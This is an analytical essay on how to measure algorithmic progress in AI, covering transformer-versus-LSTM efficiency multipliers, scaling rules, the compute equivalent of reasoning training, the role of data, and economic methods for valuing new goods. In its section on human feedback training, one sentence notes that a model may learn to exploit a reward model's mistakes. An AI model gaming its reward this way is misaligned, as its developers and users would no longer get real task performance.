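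It could also mean that the new algorithm has a large advantage only at performance levels its predecessor never reached. The multiplier would then be modest at low compute and grow with the budget, or the old method would stop improving while the new one kept improving. Either way, a small developer would gain little from the new algorithm.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained both older LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and newer transformers from scratch. The LSTM was the leading design for language models until about 2018. It processes a passage one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so it tends to lose details from early in the passage. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps all the earlier words available and learns which ones to use to predict the next one. It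 can also process every word of a training passage at once, which makes much better use of modern chips, though counting operations doesn't capture this advantage.

The experiments were small, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of at most 11.2 million. Both learned from web text cut into passages of 128 tokens (word fragments). Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) for both designs. They also removed dropout, a standard LSTM technique that worsened the LSTM's performance in this setting. Without it, one test model's prediction error fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

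For each design, they plotted the lowest prediction error reached at each amount of compute. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error no model can avoid, and fitted a curve to the rest. The remaining error is A/C^a for the transformer and B/C^b for the LSTM, where C is training compute and A, B, a and b are constants. The efficiency multiplier is then proportional to C^(a/b − 1), where C is the transformer's compute, so the transformer's lead grows with compute if a is larger than b.

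According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. It increased about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the budgets of real models, adding estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. A later revision of the paper changed most of the figures somewhat:

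| Training compute | First version | Revision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× | Experiment |
| About 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 29× | Experiment |
| Typical of notable models in 2017 | 91× | 77× | Extrapolation |
| Typical of notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | 6,930× | 3,360× | Extrapolation and other studies |

The first version put a typical notable model in 2025 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP and its multiplier over an LSTM at 21,400×. The largest training runs use far more compute, so their multiplier would be higher if the curves held at that scale.

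The measured figures come from very weak models. The 6.3-fold lead was at an error of 5.3, where the model was about as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. At the 26-fold lead, it was as if the model were choosing among about 80. Neither model would be useful in practice, so the experiments measure efficiency at performance well below any capability people care about.

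### Two large changes and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its newer components for older ones, one at a time, to measure how much each had improved efficiency. A newer way of recording word order gave a 1.44× gain, and a newer formula for the output of each unit gave 1.17×. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network gave 1.87×, and simplifying that step gave another 1.09×. Replacing a simple rule for updating the parameters with a more elaborate one, AdamW, gave 1.87×, or 1.67× in the paper's revised version. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less than 5% difference.

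Even these modest gains overstate the refinements' combined effect. Multiplying the separate effects of four of them gives about 3.4×, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each new part contributed. They also found that the papers introducing these refinements usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did. Both findings are reasons to distrust any estimate of algorithmic progress that multiplies published gains together.

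The transformer without the four refinements improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so a larger compute budget would not make the refinements much more valuable, at least within the range of the experiments.

The other large change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling rule, known as the Kaplan rule after its lead author, called for a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text for a tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, a rule named after Chinchilla, the model it trained that way.

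The Kaplan rule did little harm at the scale where OpenAI had tested it, but as budgets grew, it took models further from the right balance. Forethought estimates that the two rules perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla rule made training 3.7 times more efficient at the 2023 budget and nearly 10 times more efficient at the 2025 budget. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it mattered little until training runs became enormous, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

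In the 21,400× total gain for 2025, the switch from the LSTM to a Kaplan-style transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5. Most of that is an estimated twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of the many sub-networks ("experts") process any given word. Gundlach and colleagues took this estimate from other studies.

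Forethought calculates from the paper that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the total gain would have been far smaller, at 155×, and nearly all of it would have come from the switch to transformers.

### Fast progress and no progress at once

When a new architecture's efficiency advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older architecture it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithm, each trained with more compute than the last. If compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, as it has historically, their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by 63% a year. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so by that measure efficiency doesn't improve at all.

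Both figures are correct, but anyone who measured progress from the LSTM and extrapolated would forecast rapid algorithmic improvement in a field where algorithms had stopped improving.

The usual way to avoid this is to update the baseline, but that has a drawback too. Comparing against the previous year's best transformer would measure only the gains from recent ideas, and only at the scale where someone made the comparison. It would miss the gains from an idea that becomes valuable two years later, when budgets are larger, because by then the idea would no longer count as new.

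### Can the curves be extended that far?

The transformers in the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs used less than 10^17. Extrapolating to 2 × 10^23 FLOP extends the transformer curve by more than five orders of magnitude and the LSTM curve by more than six. Epoch AI objects that the growth in the transformers' lead might change with scale, in which case small experiments can't show how large the lead becomes.

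The exact total shouldn't carry much weight, because small errors in the slope change it a great deal over such a wide range of compute. If the lead grew 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, it would rise from 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP to about 18,000× at 2 × 10^23. If it only doubled each time, it would reach about 2,900×. Sensitivity checks in the revised paper give a range of 485× to 35,860×, or 17× to 2.16 million× at their widest.

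Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small, and the lead author told Epoch AI that the project was short of compute. But their transformers improved with scale at about the same rate as in a larger study that used the same tokenizer. Their extrapolated lead for transformers in 2017, 91× in the paper's first version, is also not far above other estimates. Ho and colleagues estimated the advantage at 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues at 20× to 50× for about 10^19 FLOP. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. So the lead probably kept growing for at least two orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, though there is little evidence to check it against at larger scales.

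One co-author has replied to doubts about the total by saying that the main findings don't depend on it, because even a modest difference in slope would mean that much of the apparent progress requires larger compute budgets and that the measured pace changes with the baseline. This seems right, and it makes the paper's close match to earlier estimates (6,930× compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×) less important than it looks. Byrnes finds the match suspicious because the paper omits innovations that should explain part of the 22,000×, such as methods for handling long passages.

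The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Developers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. On the other hand, the passages were only 128 word fragments long, which gave the transformer little chance to use its access to earlier text. Longer passages might have widened the gap.

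The multiplier of 21,400 compares today's transformer with the LSTM of 2017, so it leaves out later improvements to recurrent networks, which read text in order as the LSTM does. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Across that range, a redesigned recurrent network called the xLSTM reached a lower prediction error than a standard transformer with the same compute. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, the company behind the xLSTM, and they mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens, which favour the xLSTM because the compute a transformer needs rises steeply with length. Still, the result suggests that the LSTM of 2017 scaled badly for reasons that later research could fix. If the transformer had never appeared, researchers would presumably have kept improving recurrent networks, and the capabilities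 that followed might have arrived later but required far less extra compute than the multiplier implies.

### What the paper left out

Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of innovations, and the twofold allowance for mixture-of-experts models looks too low. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the efficiency advantage of these models grows with compute. One model with 17.5 billion parameters was over seven times more efficient than an ordinary equivalent. Forethought also cites a study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may have benefits that grow with scale, but place them outside the period the paper covers, which ends in 2023.

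Correcting this would strengthen the paper's main conclusion. If the mixture-of-experts gain were 7× at the 2025 budget and depended on scale, scale-dependent changes would account for about 98% of the logarithm of the total, rather than 91%. But the example of zero progress against an ordinary transformer would no longer hold, because it assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain stays at 2× at every budget.

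Some of the refinements thought to give the same gain at any scale may depend on scale as well. One critic noted that contributors to nanoGPT, a public project that trains a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, got roughly a tenfold improvement from what the critic considered much the same refinements. That model has 124 million parameters, about 34 times as many as the one in the swapping experiments. The contributors also made other changes, so these refinements may not account for all of the improvement.

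*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but offers a different explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that do best at large scale because growing budgets made such algorithms useful. If so, the record partly reflects what researchers were looking for.

Epoch AI adds that scale-dependent algorithms can't explain all of the progress, since capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little. It thinks better data more likely caused that improvement.

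### Larger experiments

The larger experiments published in 2026 show whether the same pattern appears at higher compute, but they don't repeat the LSTM test because they only compare transformers with other transformers.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested a method that starts with a shallow transformer and adds layers partway through training. They fitted a separate training recipe for each design so that poor settings wouldn't distort the slopes of the scaling curves. Their method was 1.55 times more efficient than a standard transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 times at 10^25. This confirms that some architecture changes alter the slope at realistic compute budgets, contrary to what researchers have generally believed.

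The effect is small, however. The lead grows by roughly 10–15% for every tenfold increase in compute, while the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew by about 160%. Chen and colleagues also tested their curve on a model that used eight times as much compute as any they had fitted it to, and the model performed as predicted. That supports extrapolating by about one order of magnitude, far short of six orders of magnitude.

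The model in that check, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2020 on reasoning and knowledge tests, using about 20 times less compute. The new training method accounted for only a factor of 1.8, so a standard transformer with current data and settings would have been roughly 11 times more efficient than GPT-3. These savings are on a level of capability that AI had reached six years earlier, and they required no new architecture.

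In a second set of experiments, using up to 10^19 FLOP, *pretraining progress is mostly data* combined published transformer recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, all the recipe changes between GPT-2 and the 2025 model OLMo-2 made training 3.7× more efficient, a much smaller gain than the changes in data produced. This is more than the 1.33× for the four refinements above, but it covers many more changes and uses a different measure of performance. It still suggests that six years of refinements to the transformer improved efficiency less than the original switch from the LSTM.

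The experimenters caution that their models were too small to show the intended benefits of many of the refinements. Large training runs often fail in ways that small ones don't. For example, the updates to the model can grow out of control, or the chips can run out of memory. Much of the work on model design has gone into preventing such failures. A change that keeps a huge run stable might have a multiplier of about one in a small experiment, even though the large run might not finish without it. A new capability may therefore depend on a change that doesn't reduce the compute needed for existing ones.

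### AlexNet

AlexNet would be a valuable second test because the systems it beat in 2012 were of a different kind. Most of them described an image using hand-designed features, such as the direction of edges, and then trained a relatively simple program to classify it. In the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, the best entry's five guesses did not include the right label for 28.2% of images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

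In 2011, every team had an error rate of at least 25%. In 2012, AlexNet got 16.4%, while none of its rivals got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equaled less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though two years of contest results are little evidence for a trend.

AlexNet reached an error of 16.4%, which no earlier system had achieved. How much more efficient it was than the systems it beat is much harder to say, because there don't seem to be comparable compute figures for them. At an error of 25%, AlexNet may even have needed more compute than they did, since hand-designed features needed little training and AlexNet used a lot of compute for its time. It is also unclear whether the older methods could have reached 16.4% with more work. OpenAI's suggestion that such breakthroughs reduce the compute needed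 from an infeasible amount to a merely large one may be right, but this can't be confirmed for AlexNet without compute figures for the older systems.

### Savings at old levels and at new ones

The transformer brought large savings at performance levels that LSTMs had already reached. Estimates for compute budgets of around 2017 range from 20× to 91×. OpenAI found a 61-fold saving in translation, which is in the same range and involved no extrapolation. But the LSTM-based system in that comparison was three years old, and LSTMs had improved since, so the transformer's share of the saving was probably smaller. At 3× a year, a factor of 60 is nearly four years of ordinary progress, although that rate includes the transformer's arrival.

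The multipliers in the thousands all apply to levels that no LSTM ever reached. The other changes with growing benefits follow the same pattern. At 10^20 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule made almost no difference, and adding layers during training is worth only about 1.5×. So the evidence favours the view that new algorithms are far more efficient mainly at levels their predecessors never reached. The transformer is a partial exception, and the only change of architecture that researchers have measured in this much detail.

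Gradual improvement can save as much as a new architecture when the goal is to match an older model's capabilities. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open-source model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests seven years later for $73. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold drop, which leaves about 100× for better software, including 8× for better data. Both models are transformers, and the later savings at GPT-2's level were at least as large as the transformer's initial lead over the LSTM.

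## Do reasoning training and better data save compute or open new tasks?

Comparisons between architectures cover pretraining, but many recent improvements came from better data and post-training. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, although the first of them, OpenAI's o1, came out several months after April. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing faster in October 2024, by 40%.

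### Human judges and automatic checks

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns are common on the web. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. This method suits qualities that people recognise easily but can't write a rule for, such as helpfulness.

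In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, and a program applies fixed rules, instead of relying on human judges, to decide whether the answer is right. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. In a popular version called GRPO, the model makes a batch of attempts at each problem, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that nobody has to supply a worked solution, because any reasoning that leads to a correct answer earns the reward.

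Models trained this way tend to write long chains of reasoning. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that writes more tokens uses more compute on the problem and can build on intermediate results.

The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in a batch fails, because all the attempts score zero. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out much useful work. Developers can use a reward model for that work, but the model in training may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

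### What reasoning training is worth in compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute, since o1 was probably built on GPT-4o.

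On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9×. Two mathematics tests and other pairs of models gave broadly similar figures, with a central estimate of 10× and a range of 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

Epoch AI thought this gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That seems doubtful, because estimates of the transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels run from 20× to 91×. But reasoning training went from a new idea to a standard part of building frontier models years faster than the transformer did.

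Earlier post-training methods brought gains of a similar size. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser, prompting it more cleverly, or generating many answers and choosing one. Most methods improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Epoch AI gives the usual range as 5× to 30× per method. Fine-tuning for these methods typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey included no new experiments, and different methods helped with different tasks, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake.

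The reasoning estimate also leaves out the compute used to generate answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, produced outputs two to three times as long as its predecessor's even with extended thinking turned off. Turning it on multiplied the length by another 10 to 20, making outputs 20 to 60 times as long as the predecessor's. Ho and Berg attribute about half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to the longer thinking, so if the total is 10×, each contributes about 3×.

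If Anthropic had instead used ten times as much compute on pretraining, DeepMind's 2022 scaling rule implies that the model would have been about 3.2 times larger and used about 3.2 times as much compute per word. Compared with that larger model, the reasoning model would use a tenth of the training compute but roughly 6 to 19 times as much compute per answer. For a company that answers billions of questions, this might not save compute overall. Reasoning training makes more sense as a way to reach a given score without first building a much larger model.

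### Where the compute equivalent breaks down

The estimate becomes fragile when the new model scores close to 100%. In an invented example, the old model scores 50%, and each tenfold increase in pretraining compute triples the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The compute equivalent then depends on the reasoning model's score as follows:

| Reasoning model's score | Pretraining compute the old method would need |
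|---|---|
| 75% | 10× |
| 90% | 100× |
| 98% | about 3,500× |
| 99% | about 15,000× |

Near the top of the score range, a difference of one percentage point changes the compute equivalent by more than a factor of four. A few badly worded questions, or a few that leaked into the training data, could shift a score by that one point. If the old method levels off at 95%, the last two rows have no compute equivalent, even though the fitted curve gives one.

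Epoch AI warns that very large equivalents may describe a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude bigger than the largest so far. Developers could fill the gap with synthetic text, but that would probably change the curve.

On some tasks, reasoning training produces little or no gain to convert into compute savings. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. The gains were small on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location, and on a test of creative fiction.

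Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, though they found exceptions. The 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning brings no gain in ordinary work, because people who write tests prefer questions with clear answers.

### Is post-training "really quantifiable" as efficiency?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both kinds of post-training among changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. A commenter disagreed with Steven Byrnes, arguing that they can be, because a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it. Ho and Berg's calculation relies on the same reasoning.

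Byrnes answered that the post was only meant to explain two published claims about exponential efficiency gains. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate measured how well models predict text, which post-training doesn't improve. Amodei's remarks about compute multipliers didn't seem to refer to post-training either. The commenter agreed about Amodei, who discusses reasoning training separately as a change of paradigm, but still wanted to count much of that training as algorithmic progress. By this point they mostly disagreed about what the term should cover.

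The commenter also argued, in some tension with the first argument, that training on checkable answers had made advanced mathematics, programming and tool use possible, all of which were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, no larger model of the old kind has matched the new ones on those tasks, and any multiplier for them comes from extrapolating a curve. The first argument works for questions that GPT-4 sometimes got right, but Byrnes's label is closer to the truth for tasks it never completed.

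An unnamed reviewer of Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might transform the economy took a stronger view. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer called chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, "a qualitative advance over pretrained LMs", comparing it to the difference between quick intuition and deliberate thought. The reviewer believed that efficiency measurements like Hernandez and Brown's couldn't capture this advance, but didn't object to multipliers in general, since the same review calculates how the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute.

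The review seems to predate reasoning models, and Ho and Berg have since produced the kind of number it ruled out. But o1 could still be a qualitative advance even if its gain on science questions is equivalent to 9× the pretraining compute. That figure shows only that more pretraining also raises scores on those questions, not that a model with nine times the pretraining could do everything else o1 can do.

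### Giving the old model more tries

Researchers can give the old model more attempts instead of extending a curve. They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a model with reasoning training solves a problem. If the base model, which lacks that training, can also solve it given many tries, the training has reduced the compute needed for a task that was already possible. If the base model still fails after a very large number of tries, the training has plausibly added a new capability.

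*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential earlier study that applied this test. Standard training on checkable answers often improved the score on a single try, but with many tries the trained models often did no better than the base models, and sometimes did worse. That looks like an efficiency gain, with some loss in the range of problems the models can solve.

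*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) went further by getting better single answers from base models without training them. Its method favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. For example, if one complete answer has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.1, squaring both probabilities changes the odds from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. To approximate this, the method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and uses the base model's probabilities to decide which versions to keep.

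With this extra compute at answering time, base models nearly matched GRPO-trained models on the kinds of problems covered in training, and sometimes beat them on other kinds. The tests covered mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. This is stronger evidence than a high pass@k, because nobody had to pick the right answer from many wrong ones.

The result doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the same sampling method did not consistently recover the gain from training on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The experimenters did much better by letting the base model write each solution but switching to the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These switches, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

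The combination also solved more problems in 256 tries than the trained model did. So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning, and training mainly changed a small number of decisions. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how often the base model would have made those decisions by itself.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at small steps until it can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and training raises the success rate at each step from 50% to 95%. The chance of getting all 20 right rises from about one in a million to 36%. With a program to check the answers, a developer could perhaps run a million tries with the old model. If the problem takes 100 steps, success would take about 10^30 tries with the old model and about 170 with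 the new one.

The most convincing way to reconcile the results seems to be that training makes each step somewhat more efficient, and on a long enough task, that gain becomes a new capability. Reasoning training will therefore tend to look like a compute saving on tests with short solutions and like a new capability on long projects.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses repeated sampling to sort problems into those a model can already solve, those it solves only after many tries, and those it doesn't solve at all. It argues that a suitable curriculum can teach the model to solve problems just beyond its current ability, whereas standard training gets no signal from them.

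How much reasoning training helps also depends on the model it is applied to. Epoch AI notes that it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A multiplier of 10 for a model like GPT-4o might therefore be close to 1 for a much weaker model.

### Is it mostly the data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from better data. Millidge would count data separately and thinks it accounts for much of the progress that compute doesn't explain. Millidge offers this as a judgement from experience in the field, without detailed evidence.

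The main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. Millidge describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs much better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data was larger and included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to the tasks developers test models on. Microsoft's Phi models, which also relied on carefully chosen and synthetic data, improved substantially at a fixed size and compute budget.

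Millidge also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as Millidge could tell. Experts with doctorates and medical degrees wrote questions and step-by-step solutions for the two companies. Developers also paid for replicas of websites and computer systems for models to practise in.

Better data could help explain why estimates of software progress are so high. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough for that. Better data and distillation could account for some of the gap. Distillation alone cut DistilBERT's compute more than thirtyfold, not counting the teacher's compute.

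Ho isn't convinced that this explanation accounts for the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. These exclusions are imperfect, since developers rarely disclose everything in their training data. They also don't remove the effect of ordinary filtering of web text, which is a large part of what Millidge means by data progress. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against distillation as the whole explanation than against better data in general.

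Millidge proposed training old and new model recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. A small-scale experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* later did almost exactly this. It credited changes in model recipe between 2019 and 2025 with a 3.7× gain in training efficiency, and changes in data with a 12.0× gain.

This supports Millidge, but the two gains don't multiply. Their product would be 44×, but the experimenters found that changing both at once gained 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. Updating the data first gives 12× from the data and then about 1.25× from the model. Updating the model first gives 3.7× from the model and then about 4× from the data. The measurements are noisy, but the division of credit clearly depends on the order. Data contributes more either way, though only barely when the model is updated first.

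The data gain may also be smaller for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so it benefits a lot from filtering, whereas a large model may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. The experiment also excluded synthetic data, expert-written data and all post-training, which are central to Millidge's argument.

New data can open new tasks and still look like a loss of efficiency if the tests cover only old ones. In the experiment, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, medical papers and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters think this is because code and legal opinions do little to help with their tests, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A model trained on the Pile might write programs that one trained on OpenWebText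 couldn't, but the experiment still measured a loss of efficiency.

Millidge also points out that Llama 2 probably stores far more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for this, so nobody counts it as lost capability. Filtering training text to suit a known test is close to a pure efficiency gain. Adding a subject that the old data lacked is more than an efficiency gain, because more compute can't teach a model facts that appear nowhere in its training data.

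Reasoning training makes the contributions of data and algorithms even harder to separate, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result belongs to each. The commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that checkable problems would be useless without an algorithm that could learn from them, and that better algorithms produce better synthetic data. Millidge agrees in part, calling training on checkable answers the main algorithmic exception, but stresses that it depends on the datasets. Millidge adds that this training began to work partly because better data had made models good enough to earn some reward at the start.

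### Could older methods have proved the same theorems?

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. These results are good test cases for new capabilities because no earlier system had proved them, however much was spent. They are also where older methods are most likely to succeed through repeated attempts, because a proof checker can find one valid proof among a billion failed attempts without human help.

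More compute might have been enough for an older model to complete a long task, depending on how often it got each step right. Suppose a proof depends on 100 decisions, and the older model makes each one correctly 90% of the time. It would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. At 50%, it would need about 10^30 attempts. If each took 10^15 FLOP, the total would be 10^45 FLOP, a billion billion times as much as a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The older method could then reach the proof in principle, but not in practice.

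Checking each step separately would be of limited help, because a proof checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it will help solve the problem. Choosing which results to pursue may be most of the difficulty in an open problem, and training seemed to change this kind of decision in the AIME experiment.

The comparisons of base and trained models use competition problems and similar tests with known answers, so they don't show what would happen on an open problem. A fair trial would take a problem the newer system had solved and give it to a model from before reasoning training, along with a proof checker and at least as much total compute as the newer system used, including its failed attempts. The experimenters would also have to match the mathematics in the two models' training data. If the older model succeeded, the trial would give the first real compute multiplier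 for such a proof. Failure at 1,000 times the compute would show only that the multiplier was probably above 1,000 or didn't exist.

The answer for mathematics might not carry over to other work. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. This gap matters because software engineering is worth far more to most customers than mathematics.

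## How can AI's economic gains be divided between new capabilities and lower costs?

Advances that are hard to compare in terms of compute can be compared in terms of money. Economists distinguish process innovation, making the same product for less, from product innovation, making a new or better one. A cheaper image classifier is a process innovation, while the first model to write working programs looks like a product innovation.

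Whether an AI advance counts as a new capability or a lower cost depends on whose earlier products one compares it with. Machine translation was a new capability for AI, but people had paid human translators for centuries, and for them it was a cheaper version of an old service. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, think one can probably argue either side for most groundbreaking products. For example, one could describe radio as entirely new, or as a faster newspaper, a more versatile player piano and a cheap concert hall with worse sound.

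To divide AI's gains, we compare what AI can do now with what it could do before, so translation counts as a new capability even though people could already translate. But the human alternative still limits what the capability is worth. If a person would do the same job equally well for $20, nobody gains more than $20 when a machine does it.

### Products with no earlier price

A price index tracks how much people must spend to stay equally well off as prices change. Price cuts on existing products are easy to account for. If a product makes up 10% of spending and its price halves, the index falls by about 5%, and the same income buys about 5% more.

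A new product has no earlier price to compare with, so US statisticians have mostly waited before adding new products to the price index. Bresnahan and Gordon note that the video recorder entered the US consumer price index in 1987, about a decade after it began selling in volume. The index reflected changes in its price from then on, but left out any earlier price cuts and the gain from having video recorders at all.

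*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) fills in the missing price of a product before it existed with its virtual price, the lowest price at which demand would have been zero. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks in 1940. If the only possible buyer values a product at $20, its virtual price is $20, and selling it at $5 is equivalent to a price cut of $15. With many buyers, the gain is the area below the demand curve and above the actual price.

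Hausman applied this method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He estimated that the virtual price was about twice the actual price and that consumers gained $78.1 million a year. The estimated gain fell to $66.8 million a year when he accounted for General Mills' ability to charge more for its other Cheerios.

The estimate seems high for a new flavour of Cheerios, and it depends on how demand behaves at prices nobody ever charged. When Hausman used a different standard equation for demand, the virtual price became infinite and the gain roughly tripled. In a comment published with Hausman's paper, Bresnahan suspected that even the lower figure was too high, because national advertising could have raised sales and prices together, making shoppers look less sensitive to price than they were. An estimate for AI would have the same problem on a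 larger scale, since it would depend on how many people would buy a coding assistant at many times its current price.

### The price of light

Another approach is to price the service instead of the product. The economist William Nordhaus did this for artificial light in the 1990s. The conventional method adds up changes in the prices of the things people bought to make light, and by that method the price rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017). Nordhaus also calculated the price of a lumen-hour, a fixed quantity of light. A candle gives off 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so it produces 13 lumen-hours in an hour. The price per lumen-hour in 1992 was about one three-hundredth of its level in 1800.

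If we track the price of light, the electric bulb needs no virtual price, because it continues a long decline in that price. One could treat AI similarly by tracking the price of a translated page or a working program, whether a person or a machine produced it.

This works well for light because the light from many candles adds up, but many weak models together often can't do the work of a strong one. Bresnahan and Gordon describe Shane Greenstein's study of a similar problem with computers sold between 1968 and 1981. If two small computers couldn't run a job that one large computer could, Greenstein treated the large one as a new good. These new capabilities provided as much as half of buyers' gains in the 1970s, and the falling price of computing power provided the rest. The study is probably the closest precedent for AI, but Greenstein assumed that all buyers ranked computers on a single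 scale of performance, which is harder to assume for AI models that are good at different things.

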